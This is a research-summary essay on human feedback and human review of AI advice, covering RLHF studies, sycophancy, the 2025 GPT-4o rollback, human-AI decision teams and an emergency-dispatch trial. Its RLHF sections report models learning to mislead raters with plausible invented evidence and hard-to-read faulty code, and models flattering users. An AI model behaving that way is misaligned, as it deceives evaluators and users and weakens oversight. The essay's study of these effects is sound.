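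People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Part of the improvement came from training on the written answers, and training on the rankings added more.

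The work suited human raters because more than half of the prompts asked for brainstorming or new text such as a story, which a careful reader can judge by reading. But the raters had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

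### When wrong answers become more convincing

In RLHF, raters' judgements change the answers the model produces, whereas mislabelling a photograph leaves the photograph unchanged. If raters tend to be impressed by invented statistics, the reward model learns to score them highly, and training then makes them more common. Training therefore exploits the errors that raters share, which voting cannot remove.

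*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In a reading task, 35 evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid evaluators more for correct judgements.

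They trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was simply whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but the raters did much worse:

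| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after | All judgements wrong before | All judgements wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of errors that a rater catches, *c* in the earlier formula, fell from 0.59 to 0.35 in the first row and from 0.70 to 0.52 in the last. After the task-specific training, raters caught fewer errors than the half they would have caught by tossing a coin.

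Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it. But its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the programmers wrote, whereas the earlier model's typically failed the first test. In the reading task, the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more plausible.

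Researchers dispute how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model in the reading task was never given the passage. The language model was given so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. As a result, the language model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the same newer model but the passages cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance.

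The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The researchers who ran it accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long document either. The results are consistent with both positions. The original experiment probably exaggerates what a competent developer's training would do on questions that a judge can check. It remains a fair warning about questions that the judge can't check, where training can only reward persuasiveness.

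Raters may also have no firm preference to report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not object in 91% of these cases, and many praised the rejected answer. This suggests that many of the original choices were close and might have gone the other way on another day, though it does not prove that they were wrong, since the swap came after the choice.

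Wu also swapped labels in a public dataset to test how much harm unstable choices could do. Swapping 10% at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 30% did far more harm when the swaps were among the closest pairs than among the clearest ones. Real raters presumably waver most on close pairs.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

A rater who could easily spot a falsehood may still prefer an answer that agrees with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found this behaviour in five assistants from three companies. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers.

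"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human preferences explain why models tend to agree with users, using 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, although people also favoured truthful answers. In a further test, crowd workers without internet access chose between a correction of a common misconception and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. For the hardest ones, the preference model used to train Claude 2 favoured the false answer 45% of the time.

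More recent evidence suggests that raters' bias towards agreement is weaker than this might imply, and that it depends heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly disfavoured it.

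A weak bias can still have a large effect after training. If training fully optimises the score minus the drift penalty, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(*r*/β). Training therefore multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer against a correcting one by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the gap is 0.20. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time before training will do so 65% of the time afterwards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops the general case and shows that only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create such a gap. A developer who wants to prevent it should look at those comparisons first.

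In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

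Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. The release was complete on 25 April, and the rollback began three days later. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's specification for its models had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over such concerns even when user tests look good.

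These users knew what they liked, but a pleasant answer can be bad for the person who receives it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict. A thumbs-up at the end of that conversation would record only that the user enjoyed it. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), most preference datasets have this limitation because they capture what people want in the short term.

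### Helping the rater, or doing without one

A rater who cannot judge an answer can be replaced with a better-qualified one, but experts also need time. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study all had experience with the language they were checking, yet they approved nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs within ten minutes.

A second model can help by criticising the answer before the person rates it. If the critic points out that a program crashes when given an empty list, the rater can confirm this in seconds, but finding the bug unaided might take the full ten minutes. A model can also write test cases, divide a long task into parts, or debate another model in front of the rater. Wen and colleagues complain that researchers had tested few of these methods on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here. A critic can also report flaws that don't exist,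 and a rater who trusts it will then reject good answers. Criticism therefore helps most when the rater can verify it. Whether people can verify what a model tells them is also a question for the explanations shown to reviewers of other AI advice.

Raters can also comment on particular passages instead of choosing between whole answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), training on revisions of those passages worked better than existing methods. The experiments used a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters.

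Developers can also replace human raters with a model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges answers against a written list of principles. AI feedback costs far less than human feedback, and a developer can correct a bad principle more easily than a habit shared by thousands of raters. Claude 2's preference model used human feedback for helpfulness and AI feedback for harmlessness.

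A model's judgements depend heavily on how developers word the criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. A small model trained under criteria that emphasised such values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained under criteria that played them down. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the Claude 2 preference model's input, it selected fewer sycophantic ones.

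AI judges can be unstable too. Wu found that most of them detected when an experimenter misreported their choice, but when explicitly pressed to change it, they typically did so in about nine cases out of ten. This matters less in training, where nobody normally challenges a judge's choice, but it does mean that an AI judge's stated preference is no more fixed than a person's.

When a computer can check an answer, people don't need to rank the alternatives. Developers can compare a solution to a maths problem with the known result, or run a program against a set of tests. If the user asked for every sentence of the goldfish poem to begin with the letter "g", they can check that automatically too. Training a model with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its weakness is that the checks can be incomplete. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programming model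 received an automatic reward for passing two easy tests, which were not enough to establish that a program worked. When the researchers rewarded full correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

### What developers still use human rankings for

Leading developers publish too little to show how much of their training still depends on human rankings. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most of them rely heavily on RLHF but disclose little about the process. *Who's in Charge?* also says human feedback has "a central role", alongside synthetic training data generated from written specifications. Lambert, who has worked on training open models, considers the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models unknown. In the Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026), he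 guessed that some human preference data remains but that synthetic data plays a much bigger part.

Published training recipes show that the main target has changed. InstructGPT was trained mainly to score well with a reward model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, was trained mainly on answers that a computer could check. In 2026, several developers have trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then combined their abilities in one general model. Reward models still have a place in this work, but Lambert no longer regards them as the central target.

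Human rankings nevertheless remain a substantial business. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. The supplier delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones for poor quality. Rankings of another model's answers are less useful for training, so developers want comparisons of answers from their current models and may have to buy new comparisons as those models change.

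Developers also use people's preferences to test models before release. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes side-by-side comparisons by users, thumbs-up ratings and hands-on testing by staff, as well as rewards for correctness, safety and compliance with the company's written specification. It makes sense to combine preferences with these other rewards. People's reactions are good evidence of whether an explanation is clear or a reply has the right tone, because those reactions are a large part of what the developer wants to know. But a preference between long proofs is useful evidence of their validity only if the rater can find the mistakes, and a model trained on the preferences of raters who can't may simply learn to write proofs that look convincing.

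Lambert says the other main use of human data is now writing prompts and difficult tasks for models to train on. This gives experts a better chance to apply what they know. Someone who sets a problem can work out the answer beforehand and decide how to check it, instead of having a few minutes to judge an argument that training has made persuasive.

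## Judging advice from a system that cannot be seen into

A reviewer of automated advice may see only a conclusion, such as "refuse this loan, 87% confident", whereas someone comparing two chatbot answers can read both in full. The advice is opaque if the reviewer cannot see the reasons for it or cannot follow them in the time available.

### Where opacity comes from

The best-known source of opacity is the model itself. A neural network uses millions or billions of learned numbers to compute an answer, and a loan officer could read all of them without learning why the network turned down an applicant. Developers therefore often use a separate method to explain the model's answers. One popular method, LIME, makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the resulting answers to show which parts of the input mattered most. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment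 Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, warn that such approximations may not capture everything the original model does, and that small changes in the input can alter the explanation dramatically.

Even a simple rule is opaque if the reviewer cannot see its data. The rule "flag customers who have missed three payments" is easy to understand, but a reviewer who cannot open the payment records cannot tell whether a customer missed the payments or a clerk entered them late.

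Reviewers need to know whether a model's confidence scores match its accuracy. If a model is right in 87% of the cases that it scores at 87%, the score is a useful warning, although it doesn't show which 13 in 100 are wrong. Neural networks often produce scores that don't match their accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had to correct their model's scores before showing them to people. A reviewer who sees only "87%" can't tell whether anyone has corrected the score.

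Lack of time can make any recommendation opaque. A forty-page report with all its sources attached is useless to someone with one minute to read it. Srivastava and Feigh add that designers sometimes deliberately leave out the reasons for a recommendation, because this seems to speed up decisions. The software then gathers and interprets the information, and the person has to work out the reasons from the recommendation alone.

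Suppose a reviewer has only the recommendation and a general impression of the system to judge by. Right and wrong recommendations look the same to her, so if she rejects 20% of them, she rejects 20% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, *c* and *s* in the earlier formula are then both 0.20. If the system is right 90% of the time, final accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Any rejection lowers accuracy when the system is right more than half the time, so her best policy is to approve everything, in which case her review does not improve accuracy.

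*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a more general result. A person and an AI usually can't be more accurate together than the better of them alone if the rule for combining their judgements depends only on how accurate each is overall. To do better, the person or the AI must catch the other's errors in particular cases. The psychologist Paul Meehl called some of these "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can safely overrule it.

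### Pairs against the better of the two

Experiments suggest that people working with an AI seldom manage this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To pool tasks with different scoring, it used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. A negative value means the pair did worse than whatever it is compared with.

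| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … in deciding tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in creating tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The AI usually helped people, but on average an organisation would have got better results by using either the people or the AI alone, whichever was stronger.

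Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, such as writing or making images, so the gain on those tasks could be due to chance. The difference between creative tasks and decision tasks is better established. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

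The relative strength of the person and the AI mattered most. One set of experiments in the collection used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and reached 69% with the AI's help, which was worse than the AI alone. They classified images of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which means they corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the difference to people being better at judging when to trust their own answer on tasks they are good at.

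These averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because results varied greatly between experiments. They also weight all errors equally, so they can undervalue a person who prevents rare but very harmful mistakes. And "the better of the two" is a demanding standard, since an organisation may not know beforehand which one will be better.

Most of the experiments predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But only 171 of those results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The team checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage,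 so some of the extracted figures may be wrong.

People can improve on the results of an AI that outperforms them. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 39% alone, but the gap between it and GPT-4o shrank dramatically when people worked with the models. The study points to people's skill in drawing information out of the model, checking it for errors and relying on it to the right degree.

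The losses elsewhere can come from accepting bad advice or from refusing good advice, and the averages don't separate the two. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that people rely too little on AI more often than too much. But Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical cases and describe a "dominance trap", in which people correct the AI less when it is much more accurate than they are. They also found that a person and an AI together can outperform either alone despite automation bias, as long as the two tend to make different errors.

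### Explanations that persuade

Developers have long hoped that explanations would help people recognise bad advice. In many early experiments, people did better with an explained recommendation than alone, but this does not show that the explanations helped them recognise bad advice. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI was more accurate than the people in all these experiments, so anything that made people agree with it more often would raise their accuracy, whether or not they understood the explanation. In one study of fake reviews, people scored 51.1%, the AI 87.0% and the pair 74.6%.

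Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. People who scored above 90% on the reviews earned a bonus, which they could not get by just copying the AI.

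Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the AI's answer and, in some versions, those that supported the opposite answer. For logic questions, it was a short written argument.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, which was also better than the AI did alone. When highlights were added to explain the AI's answer, accuracy was 88%. None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy on any task, even when a person had written them. People who saw an explanation for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

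Book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer improved people's performance on them by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise most of the AI's mistakes unaided. Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

Participants in this experiment learned after each answer whether they had been right, which is unusual. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that people received such feedback in only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions without practice. Where people had explanations but no feedback, human–AI pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was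 +0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

Feedback could plausibly teach people which explanations to distrust. But no experiment in the collection compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may account for the result. The beer-review experiment is another reason for caution, because people given feedback did better than the AI whether or not they saw explanations.

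### Deciding before seeing the advice

A different remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The rest of the time, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

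In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a warning that the AI was unsure. The researchers compared these with three "cognitive forcing" designs. One made people choose before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The table gives the results for finding the right ingredient.

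| | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When people were forced to think, the share of the AI's errors they corrected rose more than threefold, but they still did far worse on those questions than people without an AI. Their overall score hardly changed. The figures imply that their accuracy on questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. The AI alone would have scored 75%, well above every group.

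The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than the other two. People tended to like and trust a design more when it left them worse at handling the AI's errors. An organisation that chooses software by asking users which version they prefer may therefore choose the wrong version.

There is still a good statistical reason to get a reviewer's answer before showing her the AI's advice. Suppose the AI is right on 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the reviewer on 80, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 71 cases and be right on 68 of those. Of the 29 cases where they disagree, the AI will be right on 17 and the reviewer on 12. The reviewer can leave the 71 cases alone and spend her time on the 29. If she settles more than 17 of them correctly, the pair will get more cases right than the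 AI alone. Had she seen the advice first, she might have talked herself into agreeing, and she would not have known which cases to recheck.

Judgements that people and AI make separately can also be combined without discussion. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written medical cases, groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or models alone. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, this is because people and machines make systematically different errors. But a person must do the whole task every time, so the AI saves no work.

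### The cost of checking

Reviewers have limited time, so on one view an explanation helps them catch errors only if it makes the advice quicker to check. Suppose that a system is right 90% of the time and that catching an error saves ten minutes of later work. Even a perfect check then saves an average of one minute per recommendation. Checking by redoing a five-minute task would take more time than it saves, but an explanation that cuts the check to 20 seconds would make it worthwhile. If the system is right 99% of the time, the check must take less than six seconds to save any time.

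This would explain why highlighted words helped so little. A person must read a beer review to know whether it is positive, and highlights don't make that any quicker. Readers may even stop early because of them. Bansal and colleagues describe a review with a favourable opening, which the AI highlighted, and a negative ending that a hasty reader would miss. An argument for one answer to a logic question is no better, since the reader still has to work through the question to find any flaw.

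Information about the task can make advice easier to check. Srivastava and Feigh analysed data from 180 people who chose landing trajectories with the help of a sometimes faulty recommender. Some saw relevant information that the recommender had used. Others saw a one-sentence explanation that always supported the recommendation, even when it was wrong. Both groups agreed with the recommender equally often, but those who saw the information were less inclined to over-rely on it and better at identifying the conditions in which it failed. The comparison is less secure because the data came from an earlier experiment. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, evidence without a verdict similarly helped people without misleading them.

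However, reviewers need a reason to check advice, even when checking is easy. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary explanation included a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed within seconds that, say, the rice was missing, yet people found the right ingredient in only 8% of such cases. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people form a general opinion of the AI's competence instead of evaluating each explanation, and that the mere presence of an explanation can improve that opinion.

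*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which people were more likely to question an AI's decision when its written and visual explanations conflicted. When both explanations were wrong in the same direction, they could doubly mislead people.

In the 2026 analysis of generative AI, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This does not necessarily contradict the effort-of-checking view, because the explanations may have persuaded people to agree with the AI without checking its advice. The AI was on average much better than the people at the decision tasks, so agreeing with it more often would have improved their results even if they checked nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory and do not report that explanations helped pairs outperform whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

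### Several options instead of one

A system can also let the reviewer do more than accept or refuse its advice. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage electricity grid, uses a tool called GridOptions to help operators deal with congestion, which occurs when lines would carry more power than is safe. Operators can often relieve a line at little cost by changing how lines connect at the substations, which reroutes the power. There are too many possible combinations for a person to explore.

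*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covered nine substations. Each evening, it takes the next day's forecasts of supply and demand and uses a fast approximation to calculate the flows for every configuration within its limits. It then searches for plans that set the configuration for every hour of that day. The plans have to balance five aims. Two concern safety, which means keeping loads low in normal operation and keeping them low if any one part of the grid fails. The other three keep the plan simple, for example by switching as seldom as possible.

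No plan is best on all five, so the tool doesn't choose one for the operator. It groups similar plans, keeps about 20 to 30 that differ in their strengths or in the substations they use, and runs these through the simulator that operators normally use. The operator sees a table with the highest load in each hour, the number of substations to switch and the hours when the load exceeds a warning threshold. A plan might remove every overload except one but require two switching actions in the morning. The operator can open the detailed flows behind any figure and compare the plan with doing nothing.

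The opacity of neural networks is hardly a problem here, because an operator can use the simulator to see what a plan would do without knowing how the search found it. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe this as giving evidence for and against a range of options, and say it reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

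Nobody has yet shown that it does. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%, and that the plans were significantly better than the ones operators often consider. These results measure the quality of the plans, not how well operators choose among them.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool with all eight senior operators who used it. On scales from 0 to 100, the operators averaged 90 for completing tasks and 69.2 for trust. Three of them also rated its usability at 91.7 and the workload at 0, but the researchers had picked two of the three because they had done especially well on the tasks. The tool never gave poor advice during the test, so the study could not measure whether operators would notice it. TenneT employees led the evaluation.

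Viebahn and colleagues worried that a new set of plans every day would overload operators, who must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. Computing new plans also took too long. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist, which the team would update perhaps once a month after discussing new plans with the operators. The tool still recalculated the effects of these plans each day. A shortlist makes each plan easier to judge, but an operator can't choose a better plan that isn't on it. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026), which presents an exact method for finding the best trade-offs, does not compare its results with those of GridOptions.

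Control-room staff at Swissgrid, Switzerland's grid operator, asked why a machine should suddenly be better than they were at activating control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance. The company worked to get them to use its Optimizer, a decision-support tool, as often as possible, and later turned it into a fully automated autopilot (Swissgrid, 2026). Staff who use such a tool often have stopped refusing its advice, but they may still be unable to tell good advice from bad.

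GridOptions also depends on operators having an evening to plan. Based on observations of operators at TenneT, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports that their decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecasts were. The day before, operators have time to compare plans, but forecasts are uncertain. When a line fails unexpectedly, the problem is clear but they have to act immediately. For that situation, the paper proposes that the operator tell the tool which region to work on and give it less than five minutes to find a workable plan. The current tool can't take such instructions, because it only gives advice and operators can't respond to it.

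## Emergency dispatch and disaster command centres

Emergency dispatchers have even less time than grid operators. When a caller reports that someone has collapsed, the dispatcher must work out over the phone whether the person's heart has stopped, and if so talk the caller through chest compressions until an ambulance arrives. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) report in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* that dispatchers fail to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital. Those callers then miss the chance to be guided through resuscitation.

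### The Copenhagen trial

The emergency medical service in Copenhagen, which covers 1.8 million people, installed software that transcribes each call as it happens. Every second, the software uses everything said so far to estimate the likelihood of a cardiac arrest. If the estimate passes a set threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher, a nurse or paramedic, may ignore the alert. A dispatcher who accepts it should immediately send an ambulance and a second vehicle with a doctor on board.

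Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the alerts in a randomised trial from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software flagged a call, a random-number program decided whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The researchers looked up each call in the national cardiac arrest registry and analysed only confirmed arrests, excluding some, such as those where somebody had begun resuscitation before calling. This left 654 of the 5,242 randomised calls.

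On its own, the software detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms. Of the 169,049 calls it processed, 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest. The software detected 85.0% of these arrests, and the dispatchers detected 77.5%. Only 17.8% of the calls the software flagged were real arrests, compared with 55.8% of the calls that dispatchers judged to be arrests.

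Showing dispatchers the alert made little difference to what they did:

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 | |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | 0.15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min | 0.90 |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | 0.47 |
| Average time to instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min | 0.82 |

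The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the alert had no effect. Researchers conventionally want this probability to be below 0.05, and none of the values here is that low. The recognition figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.6 percentage points to a gain of about 6.8.

### Why the alert made so little difference

On average, the alert came in time. It appeared 1.39 minutes into the call, about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. When the alert was hidden, dispatchers recognised the arrest 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Dispatchers who saw the alert evidently still asked their own questions until they were satisfied.

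The dispatchers had good reason to be cautious about the software's cardiac arrest alerts. Of the 2,581 alerts they were shown, 2,122 were false, more than four for every correct one. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software gave no reason for its alerts, and Blomberg and colleagues concede that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

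If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have caught the 54 cardiac arrests they missed across the two groups. They would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, about 28 for each extra arrest caught, and raised the number of ambulances sent out by 2.7%. By the earlier method for weighing unequal errors, this is worthwhile if missing an arrest does more than 28 times as much harm as a needless response. That seems likely in a city with ambulances to spare. It is less clear where patients are already waiting for ambulances, because a needless response may delay help for someone else.

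The alert also had less room to improve recognition than the software's overall advantage suggests. Dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, well above their 77.5% for all arrests. Only arrests that the software had flagged could enter the trial, and these were probably the ones in which the caller's words made the arrest clearest to dispatchers too. Exclusions after randomisation may also have raised the rate. If the software and the dispatchers had made independent errors, the dispatchers would have recognised only about 77.5% of the flagged arrests, and the alert could have added far more. Dispatchers in the alert group missed 22 of 318 arrests, compared with the roughly 30 they would have missed at the 90.5% rate.

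The trial was too small to show whether those eight cases were due to luck. The researchers had planned for an improvement of ten percentage points, the gap between software and dispatchers in their earlier study. But dispatchers recognised 90.5% of arrests unaided, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points would need roughly 1,700 confirmed arrests in each group. The result does not show that the alerts were useless, although they clearly achieved less than they could have if dispatchers had obeyed them.

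The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from earlier alerts what to listen for. This would have improved their performance when the alert was hidden and made the difference between the groups look smaller.

The trial also excluded the 15% of arrests that the software missed, so it couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a dispatcher misses an arrest because the software gave no alert. Dispatchers in Copenhagen had little reason to take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient's heart was still beating, since the trial hid half of the alerts and the software was out of action for a quarter of all calls. Dispatchers who worked with a reliable system for years might come to make that assumption.

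### Later work on emergency calls

The evidence from other dispatch centres is thin. In *Detecting out of hospital cardiac arrest using artificial intelligence*, the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) describes its 18-month pilot in France and Italy of a similar product from the company Corti. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a research review, lists five studies on support for dispatch decisions, only one of which was a randomised trial.

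A Canadian study addresses some of the problems in Copenhagen. According to Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?*, call-takers in several centres will work with the software in some periods and without it in others. The software will show them how likely a cardiac arrest is and why, for instance because the caller said that the patient was "making strange sounds". Such sounds account for up to half of all missed arrests. Call-takers can quickly check this kind of reason by asking about the patient's breathing. Comparing the periods with and without the software could also show what happens to arrests that it misses.

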